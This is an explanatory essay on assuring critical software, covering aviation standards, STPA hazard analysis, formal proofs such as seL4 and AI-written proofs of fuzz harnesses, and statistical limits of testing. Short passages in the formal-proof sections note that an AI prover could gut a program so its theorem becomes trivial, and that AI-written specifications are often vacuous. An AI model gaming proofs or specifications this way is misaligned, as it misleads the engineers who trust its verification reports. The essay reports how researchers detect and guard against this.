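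These objectives set how rigorously software must be developed, but meeting all 71 does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate and that engineers should not use it as one in a safety assessment. So when a fault tree gives a very small probability of losing a function, that number normally covers hardware failures, and the argument for the software's safety depends on how it was developed.

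Fault trees influence the levels. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independently developed items, ARP4754 lets a company develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. The company may then do less work on each item, but it must justify the claim that they are independent. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, civil aircraft rules also require that no single fault can lead to a catastrophic failure, however improbable the fault is. They add that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings and not in the code.

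### Losses in which nothing fails

More rigour makes a program more likely to meet its requirements, but does not help if the requirements are wrong. Leveson's objection to traditional methods of safety analysis starts from this problem. Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates into a reliability figure that people then treat as a measure of safety. This works if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, if there are no feedback loops or other indirect influences, and if engineers can study the interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment, but think software has made systems too complex for the assumptions to hold.

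One example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device in parked cars, which then could not be driven ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device, the cars and the ferries had all worked as intended, so an FMEA of any of them would have had no failure to start from.

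Leveson's alternative theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. People, software and machines keep a system within safe limits by giving commands and receiving feedback, and accidents happen when this control is inadequate. A broken part can make control inadequate, but so can a wrong requirement, a misleading display, or two controllers giving conflicting commands.

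### STPA on the wheel brake

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method of hazard analysis that Leveson based on this theory. It has four steps.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft, and on the hazards that could lead to them. For the brake, hazards include the aircraft being unable to stop on the remaining runway and the wheels locking during the take-off run. They then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the wheels must not lock during the take-off run".

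Next they draw the control structure, which VTT, a Finnish research institute, describes as a hierarchy of commands and feedback with the more powerful controllers nearer the top. The pilots are above the brake computer, which is above the valves and wheels. Commands go down, and feedback, such as wheel speed, comes back up. Every controller also has a *process model*, its stored picture of the state of whatever it controls, which for a pilot is a set of beliefs.

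In the third step, the analysts take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be dangerous. Sulaman and colleagues list the four patterns that guide this search, shown here with examples for the braking command:

| Pattern | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Command not given | The computer does not brake after touchdown |
| Wrong command given | The computer brakes during the take-off run |
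| Wrong time or order | The computer brakes before the wheels have touched the runway |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast |

The last step is to find scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Thomas (2024) gives the example of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. The unsafe action was switching off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The computer did this because its process model wrongly showed that the craft had landed. The legs had shaken as they unfolded, which made their sensors signal a touchdown. Leveson and Thomas add that these false signals were expected, but that the software requirements did not mention them. Perhaps nobody thought this necessary because the software was not supposed to be running at that point, but engineers had started it early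 to even out the load on the processor.

The analysts also look for reasons why a correct command might not take effect, such as a stuck valve or a dead pump. They then write requirements to block the scenarios. To stop the brake computer from acting before touchdown, they might require two different sensors to agree that the aircraft has landed. But at Warsaw, a strict test for landing kept the thrust reversers shut when the pilots needed them. A remedy for the third row of the table can cause the failure in the first. STPA makes this conflict easier to notice because both rows concern the same command, but the analysts must still repeat the steps with the new requirement in place.

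STPA does not calculate the probability of a loss. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that, unlike FMEA, it has no step for ranking the hazards it finds.

### What happened when researchers compared the methods

Two published studies do not fit Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods had found and many more, at much lower cost.

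Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed three systems (a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system) and used a different method for each. The students had two hours of training for each method and then up to two hours for the analysis. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in their reports, with these average results:

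| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA produced the most requirements, nearly twice as many as fault trees, but it was also the slowest method, taking about a third longer than fault trees. Each average comes from only three group reports, and the researchers did not weight the requirements by importance. The first column adds up to 100% because each figure is one method's share of the combined count for all three. Nobody had a list of the requirements the students should have found, so the figures cannot show what all three methods missed. A student in the researchers' group was developing software to support STPA, but the participants did not know the hypotheses.

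Sulaman and colleagues got a more even result from the car's collision-avoidance system. One of them found 22 hazards using STPA, and another, a testing consultant, found 21 using FMEA, for a total of 30 different hazards. The detailed comparison lists 11 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found, although the first number is 9 in a summary diagram in the same paper. STPA missed, for example, a failure to switch between automatic and manual braking, slow communications within the software, and the attacker posing as a measuring device.

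Some of these differences may come from how the study matched the methods' findings. It counts the FMEA entry for "erroneous radar and camera" as something STPA missed, but STPA's list includes incorrect input from the object-detection system, with a malfunctioning radar or camera as one cause. Each method also had only one analyst, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The study still refutes the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find.

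Two regulators have tried STPA on real equipment. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops in which 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took part. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a similar exercise with about 20 FAA experts and others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies. The aviation experts applied STPA to systems that had already gone through the standard process, then compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which they had not known about beforehand.

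In both exercises, participants found real design flaws that earlier teams had overlooked, which is better evidence than a count of requirements. But neither exercise gave a second team the older methods and the same time, so a fresh look or an expert facilitator may explain some of the success. Many of the other findings are survey answers, including most participants' belief that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. John Thomas, who helped develop STPA, was the lead author of both reports.

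The nuclear commission's staff were also concerned, most of all about a plant whose safety system had no diverse backup and whose owner relied on STPA, or a similar method, to identify all the significant hazards. The staff did not know how much the result of an analysis depends on the analysts' skill, and the commission had no criteria for judging a finished analysis.

### The reply from defenders of the older methods

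Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) reworked the wheel-brake example in ARP4761 and concluded, in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, that SAE's process has limited effectiveness for modern complex aircraft. One objection is that they reworked a textbook example rather than a practising safety team's analysis. *Issues in the Conduct of PSSA*, whose authors had helped several organisations apply SAE's guidelines, partly blames the nature of that example for misunderstandings about the purpose of one stage of the process.

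Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, defends the comparison but not all of its conclusion. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, agrees that FMEA and fault trees, as the industry uses them, miss hazards that engineers need to find. He thinks one obvious gap is that neither method includes a reliable check on whether the analysis is correct and complete. Adding such a check would by itself be a large improvement, and engineers could use it without learning a new theory of accidents.

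Ladkin also recalls that in 2010 Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist, analysed an example from a book by Leveson using Alloy, a language for building and checking logical models. Jackson found things that STPA had missed. One of Ladkin's colleagues then began a third kind of analysis and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed. Such findings show that an analysis was incomplete, but finding nothing more would not show that it was complete. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that it is difficult to assess whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard.

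The strongest evidence for the existing standards is the safety record of aircraft software. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check software properly against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. So DO-178C appears to work well for checking software against its requirements. The same record supports Leveson's view that the problem lies in the requirements themselves, and the remaining dispute is over how to find better ones.

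The standards leave room for STPA in that work. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*, revised in 2023, says that other processes may be equally effective. Companies may still hesitate to use STPA. The experts surveyed by Thomas and Van Houdt said that a manufacturer has little reason to show regulators a method that uncovers more problems, because the findings could delay certification.

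Engineers can also combine the old and new methods. In the US nuclear industry, researchers have entered STPA's unsafe control actions into fault trees, next to the failures of physical parts. The minimal cut sets then show which commands can cause harm by themselves and which can only when a part has also failed. However, nobody has measured how often the unsafe commands occur, so these trees identify dangerous combinations without showing how likely they are.

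## What formal proof can and cannot guarantee

Hazard analysis produces requirements, many of the form "the system must never do this". Testing can show that a program meets such a requirement on the inputs that testers try, while a formal proof can show this for every input, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

### How one proof covers every input

Suppose a brake program takes two 32-bit numbers, one for the position of the pedals and one for the speed of the wheels, and calculates a hydraulic pressure. There are about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, so a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to try them all. But if the program's last step replaces any result above 3,000 with 3,000 and any result below 0 with 0, an engineer can prove that the pressure always lies between 0 and 3,000 by considering only three cases, which together cover every pair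 of inputs. If the result was too high, the output is 3,000; if it was too low, the output is 0; otherwise the output equals the result, which was already within the limits.

Proofs about programs with loops also need an *invariant*, a condition that every step preserves, because a loop may run any number of times. For example, a program might read a file in pieces and record its position in the file. To prove that this position never passes the end, an engineer shows that it starts at or before the end, and that any read that starts at or before the end also stops at or before it. Together these show that the position stays within that limit after any number of reads.

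One theorem can exclude a whole class of failures. A proof that a program never reads or writes outside its allotted memory rules out *buffer overflows*, in which data runs past the end of its storage and overwrites whatever lies beyond, anywhere in the program's code. The most ambitious proofs establish *functional correctness*, meaning that the program does what a full specification requires on every input.

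The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof takes for granted, including the specification. Suppose engineers specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will rightly accept a proof that it does. The engineers should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The trusted base also includes the mathematical model of the computer or programming language, the software that checks the proof and, if the proof is about source code, the compiler that translates this code into machine instructions.

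### The seL4 kernel

A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the memory and processor time that all other programs use, so a mistake in it can defeat safeguards everywhere else. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, which presented the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do with each request, and proved that the C code never behaves in a way that the specification rules out. If the proof's assumptions hold, this one fixed program therefore avoids both crashes and unsafe operations, such as buffer overflows.

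The kernel has only 8,700 lines of C. The complete proof development came to about 200,000 lines, according to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both formal proof and random testing. Klein and colleagues spent about two person-years building the kernel and about twenty verifying it. Early use of the kernel and an attempt to adapt it to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the verification exposed another 144.

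Changing a verified program also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Donaldson writes that with more automatic tools, a proof can fail after an engineer merely renames something or reorders a few lines. Engineers at Amazon Web Services found that this brittleness grew with their code until it delayed releases.

The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by proving, for one type of processor, that the kernel's machine code matches its C code.

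The team also proved in 2011 that programs can change only the data they have permission to change, and in 2013 that a correctly configured kernel stops information from passing between programs that it should keep apart. The second result needed separate work because a program can follow a loose specification exactly and still leak information. A program can also learn something about what another program has been doing by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. The 2013 proof does not rule this out, because its model does not represent those delays.

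These guarantees cover only the kernel. A brake program written to the wrong requirements could run on seL4 without interference from any other program and still lock the wheels.

### Where researchers found bugs in verified software

Researchers can check such guarantees by looking for bugs in software that has them. CompCert, for example, is a C compiler whose developers proved that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. Donaldson reports that 6,000 of its 42,000 lines are the compiler itself, 4,000 define the languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof.

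Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and checked whether the results differed. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

Some of CompCert's errors were in its front end, which its developers had not verified. Another occurred because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor set no limit on a number that has to fit into a 16-bit field. The researchers then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code. It was the only compiler in the study with that result.

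*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems for sharing data among several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols.

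Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs about them. In 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* by kirancodes reported random tests on a verified Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on while they run. Even if a theorem about the zlib program is true of the program as written in Lean, the running program can still overrun its memory.

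The software that accepts proofs can also be wrong. Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas that have a solution only if the program could violate the specification. A separate solver, z3, then looks for a solution. If z3 reports that none exists, Verus accepts the program, so an error in z3 can produce a false proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports defects of this general kind in five solvers, including z3, and in three programs that check solvers' answers.

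Philipp's remedy is to have the solver record each step of its reasoning so that a small verified checker can test it. All 3,726 answers Philipp checked this way passed. But when Philipp swapped two of the checker's exit commands to test the verification, the altered checker still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. Philipp then extended the verification to cover the exit commands.

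A flaw in the trusted base is a common-cause failure, since one error in a processor model can undermine every theorem that relies on that model. But the base is usually much smaller than the proofs, and improving it benefits every theorem that depends on it.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Proofs were long so expensive that only a few exceptional projects used formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about 123 existing open-source libraries. Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company.

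Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from OSS-Fuzz instead of writing them by hand. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, which means running it on huge numbers of randomly varied inputs. For each library, developers have written one or more *fuzz harnesses*, short programs that take any string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. If a harness crashes, the fuzzer has found a bug. The two companies set out to prove that no input makes the harness crash.

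Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the process:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. Software joins this program to formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
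4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

Unlike ordinary bug fixing, the last step yields a theorem about the program with all its patches in place. However, an AI could make the theorem easy to prove by changing the program until it did almost nothing. The companies therefore penalise patches, give credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audit every change.

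EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, each the starting point of one fuzz test. The proofs show that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without an invalid memory access or a failed internal check, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a minute fraction of them. Some of the fuzz tests check for more than crashes. For example, a test may compress data, decompress it, and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. A proof that this test never fails also shows that decompression always restores the original data.

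Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. According to the same report, the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its compression format, a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash.

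Rocq's checker has accepted those 180 million lines, so nobody has to read them. Users still have to trust the checker, the computer it runs on, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the harness, and the theorem generated from the harness. The Linux model covers only single-threaded programs.

A proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not cover the x86 version, which consists of different machine instructions, and most servers use x86 processors. That restriction may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux only eight days after Anthropic's announcement.

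### A second read of the same file

Lim and colleagues, whose group at the National University of Singapore has studied fuzzing for a decade, object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications. They point out that developers write a harness quickly, to feed random data into a library. It usually calls a few functions in one fixed order. A proof about the harness covers only that order, but other programs may call the same functions in many other ways.

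They invented a small library to illustrate this, with three functions that open a *handle* (a record of some data and the current position in it), read bytes from the handle, and close it. A read should never copy more bytes than remain after the current position, but the code mistakenly limits each request to the *total* size of the data.

The fuzz harness for this library opens a handle, reads once into a 64-byte buffer, and closes it. Before the first read the position is 0, so the number of bytes remaining equals the total, and the incorrect limit still produces the correct result. The theorem that this program never crashes is therefore true for every input up to 64 MB, and a checker would be right to accept a proof of it.

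Suppose another program opens a handle on 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice. This is legal, since programs often read data in pieces.

| Read | Position before | Bytes left | Bytes requested | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40, including 16 from beyond the end |

The code allows the second request because it is for less than the total of 64 bytes, but the code should have copied only 24 bytes. The position is then 80 in data that is 64 bytes long, which breaks the invariant that a correct reader would preserve.

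Lim and colleagues propose applying the proof to a different kind of program, which they call a *verification harness*. It treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes", "read 40 bytes", "close". It carries out the legal ones in any order and skips illegal ones, such as reading from a closed handle. A proof that this harness never crashes would cover every program that follows the library's rules. No such proof exists for the faulty library, because one possible input makes the harness read 40 bytes twice, which crashes it.

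With the help of AI agents, they built such harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem had released. On average, the existing fuzz harnesses call 22.1% of a library's public functions, and the new ones call 89.3%. The share rises from 6.5% to 100% for cJSON, which reads a common data format, and from 58% to 93.2% for zlib. These figures are rough. They exclude functions that run only because another function calls them, so the old proofs may cover more code than 22.1% suggests. A harness also scores 100% if it calls every function just once in a fixed order, as the faulty library's harness does.

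The new harnesses are still only proof targets, which Lim and colleagues have released as open challenges. The proofs will be harder because the library's state carries over from one call to the next. A prover must find an invariant that holds after any legal sequence of calls and then show that each function preserves it. In the small example, the invariant is that the position never passes the end, but in a real library it may have to describe many linked pieces of memory and which part of the program may use each.

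The trusted base also changes, because it now includes a judgment about which uses of a library are legal. The agents inferred this from code and documentation that may be incomplete. The researchers reviewed every harness by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries for encrypting network traffic, because each has more than 2,000 public functions, which would make its harness too large to review properly.

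Lim and colleagues do not dispute any of the Anthropic proofs, but they worry that people who see "verified" beside a library's name will assume more than the theorem covers. The invented example shows that this can happen, but not how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug, although the researchers say they found new bugs when they used their harnesses for ordinary fuzzing.

### Proofs with little to prove

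When an AI writes both a program and its specification, the specification may require almost nothing, whereas a fuzz harness at least requires that the program not crash. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured this problem in a method that Li and colleagues had published the year before. A language model solves a programming exercise in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates the solution into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise.

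In Dafny, a programmer writes a *postcondition* to state what a function must achieve. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the postcondition might require the result to be in the list and at least as large as every other item. Vempaty and colleagues checked whether each accepted solution had any postcondition, and then whether it had one that refers to a definition in the accompanying specification.

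| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted solutions with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted solutions with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition. Dafny had proved some things about them, such as that they finish running, but not that they give the right answer. The worked example in the method's instructions helps to explain this. It has no postcondition, only sample inputs with expected outputs, which Dafny assumes are correct during the proof and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore put the blame on the habit of reporting the acceptance rate by itself, and not on the method.

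The 1.9% figure is harder to interpret than the 94.7% figure because the search checks only for a name. It rejects a useful postcondition that a model has written out in full, and accepts a postcondition that refers to a definition that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a solution can fail the search without being vacuous.

The paper also examines its own system, which rejects any solution that fails the search. Of the solutions that passed, 11.5% in one collection of Rust exercises and 14.8% in another still failed tests that the system had not been given. If the tests and translation tools were correct, the specifications must have allowed wrong answers. For example, the paper describes a definition of "largest number" that only requires the result to be zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it.

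*VerusEval* (2026) describes the same weakness in specifications that AI writes for Rust programs. A specification can omit a requirement or exclude valid inputs, and the program will still pass verification. Researchers can test a specification on examples of right and wrong outputs, but those examples cover only part of the program's behaviour. A proof that covers every input may therefore depend on a specification that was checked only on a sample.

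### What has become cheap

In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would transform the economics of verification. Kleppmann argued that language models' fabrications do no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model tries again. Progress since then supports the forecast. Donaldson says a sharp improvement came with the models of late 2025. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely by itself, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean.

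The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, the 180 million lines of proof about open-source libraries would have taken 18,000 person-years. The comparison is crude, because an AI's proofs may be longer than necessary and the absence of crashes is a weaker property than functional correctness. Lim and colleagues also say that the computing cost of the proofs, among other things, still needs to come down. Even so, proof is now feasible for much ordinary software that hardly anyone would have considered verifying a few years ago.

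A checker cannot reject a mistaken specification the way it rejects a mistaken proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with those tasks, but the evidence from Singapore and from Vempaty and colleagues also suggests this. In Philipp's system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, but a human reviews every specification, and the agents that write the programs may not change it afterwards. Philipp acknowledges that this restriction also protects wrong specifications.

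Similarly, a proof about a model of a real system applies to that system only if the model matches it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from the main Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. So far 4,071 functions have passed review, about 16% of the interpreter, and the work has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the theorems are about the copies, and the evidence that a copy behaves like the original comes from tests on tens of thousands of inputs. Proofs about machine code don't require copying the program, but they do need models of the processor and operating system, which people must also check against real machines.

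In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and instead name the properties someone has proved and the assumptions behind them. For one of the Anthropic proofs, the description would be something like "this program, which calls the library in this order, does not crash on any input under 64 MB, in this model of RISC-V and Linux". This is still a very strong claim, and an engineer who reads it can see what remains to be done, such as testing other orders of calls.

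How much easily produced proofs add to safety depends on where a system's dangerous mistakes lie. In open-source libraries, many are in the code, as the hundreds of bugs Claude found suggest, and proof can remove whole classes of failure. In modern aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby trace software-related accidents to the requirements, so proof would mostly strengthen the step from requirements to code, which already works well. For the Airbus at Warsaw, a flawless proof would have confirmed that the software met a faulty requirement, which was to keep the thrust reversers shut until both main legs carried enough weight. Proposals for provably safe AI also depend on someone stating the right requirements.

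## What testing can show about many failure modes

A proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down, but tests of the finished system can also reveal failures from causes the engineers never thought of. When a brake stops an aircraft correctly in a test, no stuck valve, programming error, conflict between features or unforeseen problem has prevented it from working. Enough successful tests put an upper limit on the chance of failure from all causes together.

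### The bound from a run without failures

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier demands. The probability that it handles *n* demands in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who have just seen such a run can rule out any value of *p* that would have made it very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

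(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Now take natural logarithms of both sides. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 demands without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. "95% confidence" means that a system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For 99% confidence, they need about 4,600 demands without a failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) reports that engineers ran about 46,000 test demands on the software of the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. A test of that length with no failures supports 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per demand.

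Unlike the 200 separate estimates in the earlier example, the 3/*n* bound includes *u*, the risk from failures that nobody listed. It also includes the side effects of mitigations and failures that happen only in combination, if the engineers test the same fixed system that will go into service. But it bounds only the total risk, so the engineers cannot use it to decide which failure mode to work on next.

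For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of demands:

| Required failure rate | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the figure that aviation uses for critical functions. (The same arithmetic explains why developers of automated cars need such enormous mileages.)

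### Matching the tests to real use

The bound depends on conditions that engineers often overlook. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who tells a safety assessor that an operating system has run for 100 million hours without a failure of some safety function. If the formula applied, this would support a rate of at most three failures in 100 million hours, which is better than the client needs. But an operating system receives a very long sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown, and the same sequence has probably never occurred twice. Ladkin and Littlewood see no plausible way to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

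They insist that the distributions be identical, and use a maintenance mode to show why. Some critical software has a mode in which technicians can inspect its internal data, but the software does not do its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating records don't contain that combination, because nobody counts maintenance as operation. If it sometimes occurs in a new customer's plant, the software will sometimes fail there, despite its perfect record.

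The tests do not have to match real use exactly, but a mismatch weakens the bound. If a fraction *d* of the inputs in real use are of a kind the tests never included, the failure probability is at most about 3/*n* + *d*, since at worst the system fails on all of those inputs. A mismatch of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters when the required failure probability is 1 in 1,000, but it makes the bound useless when the requirement is one in a billion.

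Engineers may not know that a mismatch exists. The developer of one moderately critical program had tried to make sure that it did not depend on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Testers must also notice every failure. A program that gives a wrong but believable answer will pass a test unless somebody knows the right answer, so the bound covers only failures that the testers can recognise.

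### Why nobody can measure one failure in a billion hours

In their 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that critical aircraft functions need. Their example was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114,000 years with ten. Even then, a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

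Engineers had hoped to save time by testing a program until it fails, repairing it, testing it again, and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, it would need 23 repairs to reach the required level of reliability. But each bug is harder to find than the one before. Finding just the last of the necessary bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

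Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, testers had run it for 6,380 seconds, 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found and removed first. The remaining bugs cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and removing one improves the program less.

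Systems that seldom have to act are an exception, because they can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing are enough on average to see one failure at the required rate. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would take at least as long as real use.

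Cheap computing has weakened another part of the argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that engineers could rarely afford more than ten test units, because fault-tolerant hardware was expensive. Today a million copies of a program could run in simulation and accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. The difficulty then lies in *d*, because the simulated conditions must match the real ones almost perfectly. Suppose a sensor fault occurs once in a million hours and always makes the program fail. If the simulator omits this fault, the program can pass 3 billion simulated hours and still fail in operation a thousand times more often than the requirement allows.

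### How much earlier evidence helps

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as how carefully its developers worked and how similar products have behaved. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined how far this knowledge could replace testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it as evidence comes in.

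Take an assessor who starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

So after a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is only one half.

A better-informed assessor can do better, but the information has to be extraordinarily strong. For one convenient family of priors, earlier evidence counts as extra failure-free hours. If the assessor wants to expect one failure in a billion hours after a 10,000-hour test, the earlier evidence must be worth 999,990,000 hours. The assessor must then have expected 1.00001 failures in a billion hours before the test, so the test adds almost nothing.

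Records of careful development seem to be worth far less than that. Littlewood points out that there was surprisingly little data on how reliable the products of a given development process are. Even good data would give only an average for that process, and a particular program could be much less reliable.

### A chance that the program is perfect

Later work made more use of earlier evidence that a program has no faults of the relevant kind. An assessor may believe this is probably true if the program is small and its developers have proved it correct. Strigini and Povyakalo combined this belief with test results in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few probabilities that seem defensible and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

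For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program is perfect, and it then runs for a year without failing. Imagine 1,000 programs that deserve the same confidence, of which 900 are perfect and 100 are faulty. All the perfect ones pass the year's test. If the faulty ones fail often, few of them will pass. If they fail very rarely, most will pass, but few of those will fail in the following year. In the worst case, which lies between these extremes, about 49 of the faulty programs pass and about 25 of those fail in the following year. The chance that a program that has passed will fail in the following year is therefore at most about 25 in 949, or 2.6%.

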